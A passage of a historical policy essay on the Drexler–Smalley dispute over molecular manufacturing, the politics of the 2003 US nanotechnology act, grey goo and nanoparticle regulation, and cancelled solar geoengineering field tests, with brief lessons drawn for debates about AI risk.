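Smalley ended his last letter by describing a talk he had given a few weeks earlier to about 700 middle and high school pupils in the Spring Branch district of Houston. The pupils had been asked beforehand to write essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". Hundreds did, and Smalley read the best thirty. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, he wrote, and most were deeply worried about what would happen as these spread around the world. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. He asked other chemists to join him in showing children that no such monster would ever exist.

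The essays are weak evidence that the public was frightened. Half of them is only about fifteen pupils, and the thirty had been chosen as the best. Smalley did not say where the pupils got the idea, but *Prey* had been in bookshops for about a year. Drexler's position by then was that factories would do the manufacturing without free-roaming replicators. He had explained this a few pages earlier in the same exchange, but Smalley's last sentence still refers to "the self-replicating mechanical nanobot of your dreams".

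Fear had been part of the dispute for years. In October 2000, when the national programme had just begun, Smalley told *Chemical & Engineering News* that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare the country away from nanotechnology. Drexler argued that the danger was a reason for the United States and its allies to pursue the research vigorously, because others might abuse the technology and failing to develop it would amount to unilateral disarmament. He also warned Smalley that false claims of impossibility would not calm the public for long, and that other scientists would face the backlash when those claims failed.

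Smalley gave technical reasons that a chemist with no interest in public opinion could also have given, so his worry does not show that his chemistry was a pretext. But the worry may explain why he said "never" rather than "not for a very long time", which would have been much easier to defend but less reassuring to a worried teenager.

### How the study of molecular manufacturing left the bill

The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates American government research in the field, began in 2000 and involved ten agencies by 2003. According to *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the House Committee on Science's report on the bill of that name, the initiative's budget request had risen from $464 million for fiscal year 2001 to $849 million for 2004. The 2003 law gave a legal basis to a programme that was already growing fast, although Muehlhauser dates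 the initiative's creation to that year.

Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute and a supporter of Drexler, testified to the congressional committee on 9 April 2003. Drexler cited her testimony when he called for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. On 1 May the committee adopted, by voice vote, an amendment by Representative David Wu that provided for such a study.

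The version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) that the committee sent to the floor headed the section "Study on molecular manufacturing". The reviewers were to determine whether people could manufacture materials and devices at the molecular scale. They were to examine the current state of the technology, identify the main scientific and technical barriers, review research that might help, and seek a consensus on feasibility. If they found it feasible, they were to estimate when commercial production might be possible and recommend a research agenda. The House passed its bill that month. AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reported that almost everyone supported nanotechnology and that the floor debate centred on its possible effects on society.

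The final law, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), instead required the National Research Council to conduct a "one-time study" of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for making materials and devices at the molecular scale. In self-assembly, molecules form a pattern by themselves as they lose energy, as water does when it freezes into ice, without a machine putting them in position. The Act kept most of the House's sentence, with the new term inserted in the middle, but dropped the questions about barriers, timing and a research agenda.

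The drafters had also taken "molecular manufacturing" out of a separate study on safety, but they left self-replicating machines in. If they meant to keep grey goo out of the law, they only partly succeeded. The U.S. Code still shows that Congress ordered a study of whether the country needed standards for "self-replicating nanoscale machines" and for their release into nature. Congress thus asked for advice on how to control the machines while removing the question of whether anyone could build them.

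Tim Harper and Paul Holister, who wrote a newsletter for the consultancy Cientifica, assumed that the new wording was a mistake by politicians who had confused self-assembly with assemblers. The journalist Howard Lovy disagreed in Nanobot's *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003). He pointed to the earlier House text and argued that people who understood the difference had checked the bill very carefully. Harper and Holister soon admitted some naivety. In a passage reprinted in Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce*, they compared the new study to an inquiry into whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick.

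The best evidence of a motive comes from the NanoBusiness Alliance, the industry's first and largest trade association. *Molecular Nanotechnology* (Rawstern, 2003), a collection of reactions to the law by a critic of the change, reprints part of a column by Lovy. In it, Nathan Tinker, the alliance's executive vice president, told Lovy that its leaders had complained that autumn to the staff of Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate committee handling the bill, about a "troublesome section" on molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines. They wanted the government to concentrate on technologies with a fairly clear market within about fifteen years.

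Mark Modzelewski, who ran the alliance, explained the change more harshly. According to Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, which quotes *U.S. News*, he said that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". He also mocked the suggestion that a "devious cabal" had pulled the study from the bill, although his deputy had described lobbying against the study.

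Tinker's account shows that the alliance asked for the change, but not that the request caused it. The alliance did have influence on the bill, since Government Executive's *New science bill resolves key House, Senate disputes* (2003) names it as the chief proponent of a clearinghouse for commercial information, which Congress included in the law. But all these accounts come from lobbyists, critics and journalists, not from the staff who wrote the new wording. The two chambers had agreed on the text before any formal conference, so there was no conference report to explain the change.

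The printed debate with Smalley cannot have caused the exclusion, though the journalist Ed Regis, whom Muehlhauser quotes, counted it as part of what may have been a decisive blow against Drexler. NIH's legislative summary, *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, lists Senate passage of the final text on 18 November and House passage on 20 November. The magazine with the debate came out on 1 December, two days before President Bush signed the law. Smalley's earlier attacks may have contributed to the exclusion.

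Adam Keiper of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, whom Rawstern also quotes, objected to the deletion. He argued that if Modzelewski and Smalley really thought Drexler's ideas were fantasies, they should have welcomed a government study that could prove it.

### The review of 2006

The National Research Council's committee held a workshop with outside experts in February 2005 and published its findings the next year. Congress had asked whether self-assembly was feasible. The committee quickly concluded that it was, because manufacturers already used it every day to make materials such as semi-permeable membranes and simple devices such as medical sensors. It then chose to address whether a manufacturing system could build complex things out of many parts with molecular precision, a broader question that was no longer in the law.

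The committee explained that self-assembly alone could not do this because it has no way to correct errors. If each joint between two parts has a probability p of going wrong, a product with n joints has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of being perfect, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. At one error per million joints, about 37 per cent of products with a million joints are perfect, but fewer than one in 20,000 products with ten million joints are. Living cells and factories avoid this problem by sorting and purifying parts at each stage, or by restricting how the parts can move. Drexler's positioning devices would restrict movement more tightly than anything chemists then used.

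The committee took a middle position on Drexler's proposals. Experimenters had already done some positional chemistry. One group had used a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose needle is fine enough to move single atoms, to drive every step of a simple organic reaction. Australian scientists had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. These experiments count against the idea that reactions always need something like an enzyme in a liquid. But they were slow and very difficult and covered few reactions, roughly as Smalley would have expected.

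To make large objects, a factory would have to work very fast with hardly any errors and almost no wasted energy. The committee acknowledged that Drexler had used accepted science to argue that this was attainable. But it found his arguments hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 writing on exploring space with rockets, and to studies of space elevators that would need materials nobody could yet make. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such factories might become, or which research would lead to them.

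This gave neither man what he wanted. The committee found no basis for a prediction as firm as Smalley's "never". Drexler had told Smalley that the proposal rested on well-established physical principles, but the committee in effect judged that principles were not enough. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the long-term theory. It also urged the separate scientific communities to make contact and agree on a few basic experiments, which Drexler and Smalley had not managed to do.

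The change in the law did less harm than Drexler's supporters feared, because the committee studied the feasibility of molecular manufacturing anyway. It did not produce the timetable or research agenda that the House had wanted, but the House bill required those only if the reviewers found the technology feasible, and this committee would probably not have done so.

### Stigma or feasibility

The record supports parts of Muehlhauser's explanation for the field's slow growth, which is that early publicity and disparagement of chemists led the chemists to shut the advocates out. Drexler did not go to the public first, since his first paper appeared in a scientific journal in 1981, five years before *Engines of Creation*. But *Nanosystems*, which contains the detailed engineering, came six years after the popular book. As for disparagement, Drexler used his open letter to accuse Smalley, a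 Nobel laureate, of misrepresentation and to suggest that critics had found no valid objection to his work. Smalley publicly shut Drexler out when he told him that he lived in "a pretend world" and appealed to the chemical community for support.

The evidence that chemists in general did the same is much thinner. All of Muehlhauser's detailed examples of exclusion, such as the threatened boycott and the changes to societies' rules, come from cryonics. For nanotechnology, he mainly mentions that the national programme left Drexler out and favoured "more feasible work" in chemistry and materials science. That phrase suggests a rival explanation, which Muehlhauser leaves open, that Drexler's work was excluded because it was infeasible.

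Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin argued in *Bounding an Emerging Technology* (2011) that publications like *Chemical & Engineering News*, which stand between scientific journals and the general press, helped to turn a complicated set of uncertainties into a contest between two extreme views. The format of the exchange fits their account. The editors asked whether assemblers were possible, which invites a yes or a no, although the two writers differed over how many reactions would work. They also gave the last word to Smalley, a chemist, in a magazine for chemists. This helps explain why readers remember a winner and a loser, but it doesn't show who was right about the chemistry.

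Money and reputation also mattered. Smalley had campaigned for the national programme, and MIT Technology Review describes him as director of a new $33 million centre for nanoscale research at Rice. The alliance's members had products to sell. If Smalley and the alliance opposed Drexler only to protect these interests, their opposition should have softened once the programme was secure. There was little time to see whether Smalley's would, because he died of leukaemia in October 2005.

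The clearest sign of stigma is that the alliance's leaders objected even to a study. When the law professor Glenn Reynolds criticized the industry's strategy, Modzelewski compared his complaints to those of a drunk who feels bugs under his skin. Reynolds was more charitable, suggesting that business people hoped the public would get used to harmless products first and then react more calmly to stranger ones. Either way, they wanted to keep the subject out of public view because of how it sounded.

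Stigma explains the wording of the law better than it explains the history of the field. Molecular manufacturing had attracted little money in the fourteen years before Joy's essay and the national programme, so stigma did not destroy a thriving field. Any harm would have been the loss of funding that Drexler's side might otherwise have received from a budget that nearly doubled in three years, and it is hard to say how much that was. An open-minded official in 2003 would have found a large theoretical literature, a few very difficult experiments with microscopes and no plan for getting from one to the other. Such an official might have funded some experiments, but probably not a factory. The field's slow growth therefore seems to owe more to infeasibility, or at least to the lack of any way to demonstrate feasibility, than to stigma.

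### Molecular machines since the dispute

Later work has supported Drexler on the early steps of his programme. In 2012 physicists in Sydney made a working transistor from a single phosphorus atom, which they placed in silicon with the tip of a microscope. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing and making molecular machines, molecules whose parts move in a controlled way when given energy. David Baker won half of the 2024 prize for designing new proteins by computer. Drexler had predicted in 1986 that biochemists would learn to do this, and in 2003 he still saw it as a step towards a molecular factory.

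Smalley could reply that most of these machines work in liquids, as he said they would have to, and that placing atoms one by one in silicon is a long way from a general method of manufacture. Nobody has demonstrated a molecular assembler, let alone a self-copying desktop factory. More than twenty years without one is some evidence for his short list of reactions, but weak evidence for "never", because governments and companies have not made the large, coordinated effort that Drexler said the task would need. The committee's 2006 verdict that some of the chemistry works, but nobody knows how far it can go, is still fairly accurate.

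People who warn about AI and the researchers who disagree with them can learn from the dispute. Drexler and Smalley began with a good deal in common, and what they really disagreed about was how many reactions would work. They could have named a reaction that Smalley thought impossible and asked someone to try it. Advocates and researchers who disagree about a danger from AI can run such tests more easily, because many of the systems already exist, and they should agree beforehand on what result would change each side's mind. Researchers should also be careful not to tell the public that a danger is impossible when they only mean that nobody has shown it to be likely. Advocates whom the experts have shut out can easily conclude that the experts have no good arguments, but Smalley's second argument was much better than his first, and Drexler needed to answer it more fully than he did.

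## What the fear of grey goo did to nanotechnology regulation

Smalley's evidence that nanobots had scared people came from thirty school essays. In 2004, Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie of North Carolina State University published better evidence, the first nationally representative survey of Americans' views on nanotechnology. They interviewed 1,536 people by telephone. About 70 per cent were somewhat to very hopeful about nanotechnology, according to Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004).

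The interviewers also listed five risks and asked which was the most important to avoid. Loss of privacy to surveillance came first, with 32 per cent. Another 24 per cent chose a nanotechnology arms race, 19 per cent chose nanoparticles that build up in the body, and 14 per cent chose economic disruption and lost jobs. Only 12 per cent chose the uncontrolled spread of self-replicating nanobots. The question didn't measure how much people feared each risk, so someone who chose privacy may have dreaded nanobots too. The institute, which Drexler had co-founded, took the result as a sign that the public had heard its balanced message, but most respondents knew so little about the subject that they had probably not heard any message about it.

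Public awareness of nanotechnology was still low in 2006, six years after Joy's essay and almost four years after Crichton's *Prey*. McCray (2013), in *Let Us Prey*, cites a survey from that year for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a Washington research institute, in which 42 per cent of Americans had heard nothing about nanotechnology and 27 per cent knew just a little.

People who learned more about nanotechnology did not become frightened of it, but most wanted it regulated. In *Informed Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology and Trust in Government* (Macoubrie, 2005), 177 residents of Cleveland, Dallas and Spokane read briefing papers that scientists and regulators had checked, then discussed them in groups. Beforehand, 54 per cent said they knew almost nothing about nanotechnology. Afterwards, half felt positive about it and 13 per cent negative. Seventy-six per cent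 thought a ban until researchers had studied the risks further would be an overreaction, and 8 per cent supported one. But 55 per cent wanted government controls that went beyond voluntary standards, and only 11 per cent thought voluntary standards would be enough.

The groups were too small to represent the country, but their participants worried about nanotechnology because of what they remembered about other products, such as the painkiller Vioxx and genetically engineered crops. They thought companies rushed products to market and politicians pressured regulators. In the 2004 telephone survey, 95 per cent of respondents did not trust industry leaders to manage the risks. Americans seem to have distrusted the people in charge of nanotechnology much more than they feared the machines.

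A few people took grey goo seriously enough to act on it. IEEE Spectrum's *Hyperbolic Reporting on Nanotechnology in Food Wreaks Havoc* describes a terrorist group that attacked a nanotechnology laboratory in Mexico and gave grey goo as a reason.

### Nanophobia-phobia

Scientists expected the public to fear nanotechnology far more than it did. When *Prey* came out, the nanoscientist Wolfgang Heckl imagined its readers telephoning their senators and Congress cutting research funds, according to Rip and van Amerom's history of the debate over the field's risks, *Emerging De Facto Agendas Surrounding Nanotechnology*. Stanley Williams, who directed quantum science research at Hewlett-Packard, said in Physics Today's *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology’s Promise and Its Potential Problems* (2004) that a hostile public was "the biggest danger we face in this field".

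Arie Rip, a Dutch philosopher of science, called this attitude "nanophobia-phobia" in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). He used "folk theory" to mean a generalisation that people draw from some experience and use to decide what to do next, without checking it systematically. The physicist Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, thought Rip's most telling example was the widespread belief among insiders that a film of *Prey* would set off a major backlash. The Center for Nanotechnology in Society's *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006) reports from Rip's article that, among the few people who had read the book, more finished it with greater interest in nanotechnology and a better opinion of it. Rip had seen the same mistake in studies he did in 1982, which found that the public thought less well of chemistry than chemists did, but much better of it than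 chemists expected.

Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) described insiders' nightmare that pressure groups would persuade the public to reject nanotechnology, as Britain had rejected genetically modified crops. Vicki Colvin of Rice University told Congress in 2003 that reactions to genetically modified organisms had gone from "wow" to "yuck" and that her field should learn from this. Rip replied that this history was wrong, because critics of genetic engineering had spoken up from the start, in the 1970s. The Cambridge hearings of 1976 are one example.

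Rip's criticism is fair, but the worry about a backlash was not foolish. British shoppers had turned against modified food, and a survey of people who had barely heard of nanotechnology could not rule out a similar reaction, because opinions based on so little information can change quickly after one bad accident. The surveys do show that no backlash had begun and that grey goo was unlikely to cause one.

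People who expected a backlash recommended opposite policies. Colvin wanted the field to take the public's concerns seriously and investigate them early. She pointed to the Human Genome Project, which had set aside 3 to 5 per cent of its federal money to study the implications of its work. Others tried to end the fear by denying the danger. After newspapers reported in April 2003 that Prince Charles was supposedly worried about grey goo, the British science minister, Lord Sainsbury, publicly denied that it could happen. Ian Gibson, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, complained that people listen when a prince speaks.

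### The moratorium call and the Royal Society report

By then the ETC Group had been campaigning for nine months about a more ordinary hazard, the possible harm from nanomaterials to health and the environment. In July 2002, four months before *Prey*, it asked companies to stop making nanomaterials until scientists knew more about their environmental effects, and it wanted the United Nations to debate the matter. In January 2003 its report *The Big Down* called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. According to Laurent and Petit (2005), in *Nanosciences and its Convergence with other Technologies*, the campaigners described four stages of the technology: simple materials, the precise positioning of tiny objects, nanorobots, and a merger with living things. They listed grey goo among the long-term dangers, but their immediate concern was that particles might accumulate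 in the body and do harm as asbestos had.

Promoters of nanotechnology were furious. They denied that there were risks and said no one should listen to the ETC Group. They were just as harsh toward milder critics. In July 2003 Greenpeace's British branch published a report in which it showed interest in the technology's benefits. It did not call for a moratorium, but said one might become necessary if industry did not pay for more research on risks. Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, who had also ridiculed Drexler, called the report "industrial terrorism".

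In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society (the national academy of science) and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology's benefits and risks. Laurent and Petit present this as a response to the uproar over the prince. He was probably not the only cause, since officials were already thinking about the subject. In a talk that February, *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, Ball (2003) said that the government had recently commissioned a task force on safety, and that the science minister had confessed that his worries centred on grey goo.

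The academies soon moved away from grey goo. At their workshop in the autumn of 2003, many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Some experts wanted more study of nanotubes (hollow carbon fibres about a nanometre wide) and other nanoparticles, which might be hazardous in unpredictable ways. The final report, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), appeared on 29 July. According to Rip and van Amerom, the academies decided that grey goo was not worth researching because they regarded Drexler's molecular manufacturing as fiction. The American National Research Council reached a less firm verdict two years later.

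The academies were much more cautious about particles. A substance can behave differently as a very fine powder, so they wanted companies to put ingredients in nanoparticle form through a full safety assessment, even if the same substance had already passed in larger grains. The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004) reported that the academies advised British and European regulators to treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as new chemicals, which would trigger tests and labels. They also wanted a ban on using free nanoparticles in the environment, for example to clean polluted ground, until researchers knew more, and they called for public debate about how the technology should develop.

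The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering considered a moratorium and rejected it. The ETC Group replied that this decision looked more political than scientific, and asked whether compulsory safety assessment before sale would not amount to a moratorium anyway. Thomas, a campaigner, wrote in *Nanotech report raises red flags* (2004) that the government had expected the academies to approve the technology without fuss, and that the plan had backfired. HM Government published its *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering report* in 2005. Rip and van Amerom write that the government broadly endorsed the findings.

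### Distraction or opening

Some people have concluded from this sequence that grey goo took up attention that toxic particles deserved, while others have concluded that it brought the particles attention that such a dull subject would not have received otherwise.

Drexler is often cited for the claim that grey goo was a distraction, since he wrote in 2004 that talk of it had diverted attention from serious issues. But the issues he named were research paths and strategic competition between countries. Grey goo probably did not distract people from the risks of toxic particles, because concern about them grew fastest in 2003 and 2004, when grey goo was most in the news.

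In January 2002 the reinsurer Munich Re raised concerns about the risks of nanotechnology and received very little response. Its competitor Swiss Re published a similar report in May 2004 that drew attention around the world, and Rip and van Amerom date the full acceptance of particle risk as a subject to that moment. *Prey*, the moratorium call and the headlines about the prince all came between the two reports. This timing fits the idea that fear of grey goo led people to take particle risk seriously, but Munich Re had also mentioned grey goo and was still largely ignored.

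The scientific evidence had also changed. By 2004 researchers had found that nanotubes caused granulomas, small lumps of inflamed tissue, in the lungs of rats and mice, and that some nanoparticles damaged the brains of fish. Swiss Re compared nanotubes with asbestos. Insurers had a strong reason to take the comparison seriously, because claims over illnesses from exposures as far back as the 1970s had cost them billions of euros, according to Times Higher Education's *Insurance industry warned of nanotechnology risks*. Swiss Re also thought that the lack of toxicological data on ordinary hazards invited "fears and alarmist scenarios". Hannover Re, another reinsurer, says in *Expansion boosted by governments* that later studies confirmed that carbon nanotubes have asbestos-like qualities and could cause mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos.

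Particle safety had supporters before grey goo became famous in Britain. In March 2002, scientists from Colvin's centre at Rice told the US Environmental Protection Agency that engineered nanomaterials might accumulate in the body. The American programme had funded research on social questions from the start, and Nordmann (2010), in *Philosophy of technoscience in the regime of vigilance*, suggests that nanotechnology may be defined by its interest in judging its own promise and peril. Officials responsible for health and consumer protection held a workshop on the risks in Brussels on 1 and 2 March 2004 (European Commission, *Nanotechnologies*, 2004). Much of this work would probably have happened without any fear of nanobots, because people remembered asbestos and genetically modified food.

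Grey goo's clearest effect was publicity. Laurent and Petit noticed that some writers used it as a catchword to attract readers before moving on to toxic materials. Rip and van Amerom think the ETC Group and the prince did something similar, and that both dropped the subject in July 2004 because raising it would by then only have isolated them. The ETC Group denied ever mentioning grey goo, although the group had listed it as a possible concern the year before.

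The strongest argument that grey goo was a distraction is that promoters could dismiss a toxicologist's warning as one more scare story. Some did, but not for long. In 2003 Sherwood Boehlert, the chairman of the House Committee on Science, dismissed the Greenpeace report with a remark about people "on the extreme". By 2005 he was asking for more money for research on risks. In October 2004 the NanoBusiness Alliance joined a council, set up by Rice University, to assess and reduce the hazards of nanoparticles. The promoters also had an obvious reason other than grey goo to be angry in 2003, because a moratorium would have stopped their members from selling new materials.

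The available budget figures do not show whether the fear of grey goo raised or lowered spending on research into nanotechnology's risks. Physics Today reported that the American programme had $961 million for fiscal year 2004 and that 11 per cent of it, about $106 million, went to research on health and the environment. That category is broad enough to include new treatments and ways of cleaning up pollution as well as studies of harm, and one year's figure cannot show a change. Rip and van Amerom describe spending on risk research as a small percentage of nanotechnology budgets even after the subject became respectable.

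Rules came more slowly than research. In 2006 the British environment department introduced a voluntary scheme for companies to report on their nanomaterials. In September 2007 the Royal Society, an industry association and others began work on a voluntary code of conduct. Few of Macoubrie's participants would have thought these measures sufficient. Grey goo was no longer part of the debate by then, so it cannot explain why the rules were so weak. Regulators had trouble defining what they should regulate, and many people in government and industry did not want to hold up a promising business.

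The fear of grey goo probably helped to bring particle safety forward in Britain, perhaps by a year or two, and there is little sign that it held toxicology back. But it also narrowed the debate. By 2004 most of those involved had agreed, at least officially, that nanoparticles were the most urgent risk and that grey goo was fiction. American social research programmes left out molecular manufacturing and the harm it might do, although the 2003 Act had allowed for work on self-replicating machines. Officials were roughly right about the hazard but misjudged what the public feared. In Cobb and Macoubrie's survey, 56 per cent of Americans had put either privacy or an arms race first, while 19 per cent had chosen nanoparticles. The new safety policy dealt mainly with nanoparticles and gave no comparable place to privacy or an arms race.

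AI policymakers can repeat this mistake by assuming that the public is panicking, or soon will be, and designing rules or reassurances for a fear that nobody has measured. They should first ask people what worries them, using open questions as well as lists, and ask separately whether they trust the companies and agencies in charge. AI is much more familiar to the public than nanotechnology was in 2004, so surveys may well find real fear, which officials should then address. But nanotechnology's promoters spent much of 2003 denying a danger that few people had in mind, while the people Macoubrie consulted wanted more testing before products went on sale and rules that companies could not ignore. An official who calls an AI risk impossible in order to calm the public may be denying a danger that few people are worried about, and will find it harder to discuss the risk later if the evidence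 changes.

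## Geoengineering field experiments that were cancelled

Nanotechnologists tried to protect their research by denying that grey goo was possible. Scientists who study solar geoengineering could not do the same, because many of them agreed with their critics that the technology might be dangerous. The critics also warned against the research itself and wanted scientists to give up even outdoor tests that were far too small to affect the climate. In the three best-known cases, the tests did not go ahead or stopped early.

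Stratospheric aerosol injection, the most studied method of solar geoengineering, would use aircraft to spread fine particles about 20 kilometres up, where they would reflect sunlight like the haze from a large volcano. The legal scholars Hester and Segall (2026) note in *The Case Against Blanket Bans* that the world cooled by roughly half a degree Celsius for about two years after Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991. Another method, marine cloud brightening, would spray fine sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to make them whiter. Neither method removes carbon dioxide from the air or stops it from making the sea more acidic.

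Particles in the stratosphere could begin to lower the average temperature within months, according to Lazard (2026) in *Planetary Power*, a Carnegie Endowment collection. Their effect on rainfall is much less certain. For some regions, some climate models project more rain and others project less. Better models would remove only part of this uncertainty, because some of it comes from the natural chaos of the climate.

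### The case against small tests

One objection is moral hazard, the worry that studying a remedy weakens the effort to cut emissions. Silvia Ribeiro of the ETC Group, which had earlier campaigned against new nanomaterials, argues in Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024) that experiments give big polluters an excuse to carry on. This could happen even if the remedy never worked, since a government might keep its coal plants open in the hope that it would. The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe how fast the same governments would have cut emissions without the research. But Hiar (2026) reported in *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* that in July 2026 a former adviser to President Trump openly proposed such a bargain, saying that embracing the research might also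 give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline.

Critics also fear that research will lead gradually to deployment. A test of equipment would lead to a small release and then a larger one, and by then engineers and investors would have a stake in seeing the technology used. The ETC Group (2024), a campaign group, cites Make Sunsets, an American start-up that releases sulphur dioxide from balloons. It says the company admitted drawing on the research of David Keith, who helped to start Harvard's experiment. This is some evidence that research leads to deployment, but the company could not have copied Harvard's outdoor test, which never took place, and it could have used published computer models just as easily.

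The most alarming prospect is termination shock, the sudden warming that would follow if a large spraying programme stopped. Particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them while greenhouse gases kept building up. For example, spraying might hold back one degree of warming that would otherwise have arrived over fifty years. If a war or a financial collapse then grounded the aircraft, most of that degree would arrive within several years, leaving farmers and wildlife little time to adapt.

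A test with a few kilograms of powder cannot cause a termination shock, because it produces no cooling that could suddenly stop. But it could in principle create moral hazard or start a slippery slope, since both depend on how people react to the research. Scientists who told critics that their tests were physically harmless were therefore usually right, but they answered only part of the objection.

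### SPICE and the patent

SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, was a project of four British universities. Most of the work was desk and laboratory research, in which researchers compared particles and modelled their effects. The project also included an outdoor engineering test, in which a helium balloon would lift a hose one kilometre above a deserted field and a pump would send water up it. The engineers wanted to see how the balloon and hose moved in the wind so that they could check their computer models of a 20-kilometre hose, which might one day deliver particles to the stratosphere.

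The test would have released 150 litres of pure water, about two baths. The team planned it for October 2011, then postponed it to consult more people. Campaigners led by the ETC Group called on the British government to cancel it. According to The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled*, the project's own public discussions showed that people could not consider the test apart from its possible uses.

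In May 2012 the project's partners agreed to cancel the test. The lead scientist, Matt Watson of the University of Bristol, explained why in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012). No international agreement covered such work, and he personally thought even a harmless scale model "somewhat premature". Someone had also applied for a patent on the delivery technology before the project began, and the full team learned the details only a year into the project. SRM360's web page *Outdoor Experiments* identifies the applicants as two members of the team. Watson wrote that the news made many members significantly uncomfortable, because all of them had agreed not to profit from the results. Resolving these issues would take so long that the test would lose its value to the project.

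Hugh Hunt, the Cambridge engineer who led the balloon work, gave a more practical explanation for the cancellation. The research council that paid for SPICE had forbidden the test until the team completed a public consultation and received its approval, which never came. Hunt said the team had had enough of waiting. He defended the patent as normal practice in engineering and said that any income would go to charities. He added that he would have been much more worried if an oil company had applied first. Both accounts could be true, but Hunt's suggests that the patent was not the only reason.

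The cancellation set the science back fairly little. Hunt's group turned to kites, the modelling continued, and John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's 2009 report on geoengineering, described the balloon as an optional extra. Although the balloon would have released only water, SPICE was closer to deployment than the Harvard experiment that followed it, because it tested a way of delivering particles. Watson reported a colleague's counter-argument that the hose would not make anything newly possible, because aircraft that could spread sulphur dioxide already existed.

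### SCoPEx and a flight that would have released nothing

Frank Keutsch and David Keith at Harvard designed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, to study stratospheric chemistry. Keutsch's laboratory, which ran the project, planned to send a balloon to about 20 kilometres and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material, preferably calcium carbonate, the mineral in chalk. Airboat propellers would mix the material into a column of air one kilometre long and a hundred metres wide. The balloon would then fly back through the column at walking speed to measure how the particles clumped together, scattered light and reacted with the surrounding gases.

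The largest release that Harvard planned, two kilograms, would come to about a quarter of a milligram per cubic metre of air if spread evenly through the column. If the team had used sulphate instead, it would have released less than a typical airliner emits in one minute of flight from the sulphur in its fuel. The eruption of Pinatubo put some 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, more than seven billion times the mass of Harvard's largest planned release.

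The chemistry mattered because sulphate, the most studied material, destroys ozone and heats the stratosphere. Calcium carbonate might do less of both, but it does not occur there naturally, and the group warned that existing simulations might make geoengineering look too good. A laboratory result had already supported this warning, and it showed that such experiments can weaken the case for deployment as well as strengthen it. Models from 2016 suggested that calcium carbonate could counter ozone loss by neutralising acids, but Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, reported that it reacted less than the team had expected when they tested it under stratospheric conditions.

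The team planned to test the balloon at Kiruna, in Arctic Sweden, in June 2021. The flight would have tested steering, power and communications, without carrying particles or a device to release them. Such a flight was fairly ordinary, since more than 300 balloons flew in the stratosphere in 2019. The team had chosen Sweden because the pandemic and scheduling problems left it without a suitable American launch. According to *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*, the team and its advisers had intended to consult the public only when the tests began to release particles.

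The Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, live around Kiruna. In February 2021 the Saami Council and Swedish environmental organisations wrote to Harvard's advisory committee, asking it to stop the flight. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* describes their objections that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large. An earlier letter, Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight*, argued that the equipment flight was meant to prepare for a later release. The Keutsch Group agreed that it needed the flight before it could do the experiment.

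At the end of March the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which runs the launch site, called off the flight. It said that scientists were divided over geoengineering, according to AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021). Harvard's committee had also recommended that no SCoPEx research take place in Sweden until the researchers had consulted people there. The committee expected a delay until 2022, and the team accepted its advice.

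The consultation never happened. The researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work, and Keutsch gave up the experiment in March 2024, as two Harvard vice provosts, Shaw and Stock, announced in *An Update on SCoPEx*. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the shutdown to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. Keutsch said only that it was time for other lines of research and that the field had changed. Keith had left Harvard for the University of Chicago in 2023. Opposition plainly stopped the Swedish flight, but it may have been only one of several reasons the project ended.

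### Alameda

Researchers from the University of Washington used a machine to spray a mist of tiny sea salt particles across the flight deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that serves as a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. A later version might spray upwards into clouds. According to University of Washington's *Cloud Brightening Study in California Is Halted by Local Officials*, the test began on 2 April 2024 and was the first outdoor test of such a device in the United States. Breaking waves throw the same salt into the air on any coast, but the machine released it in a concentrated plume.

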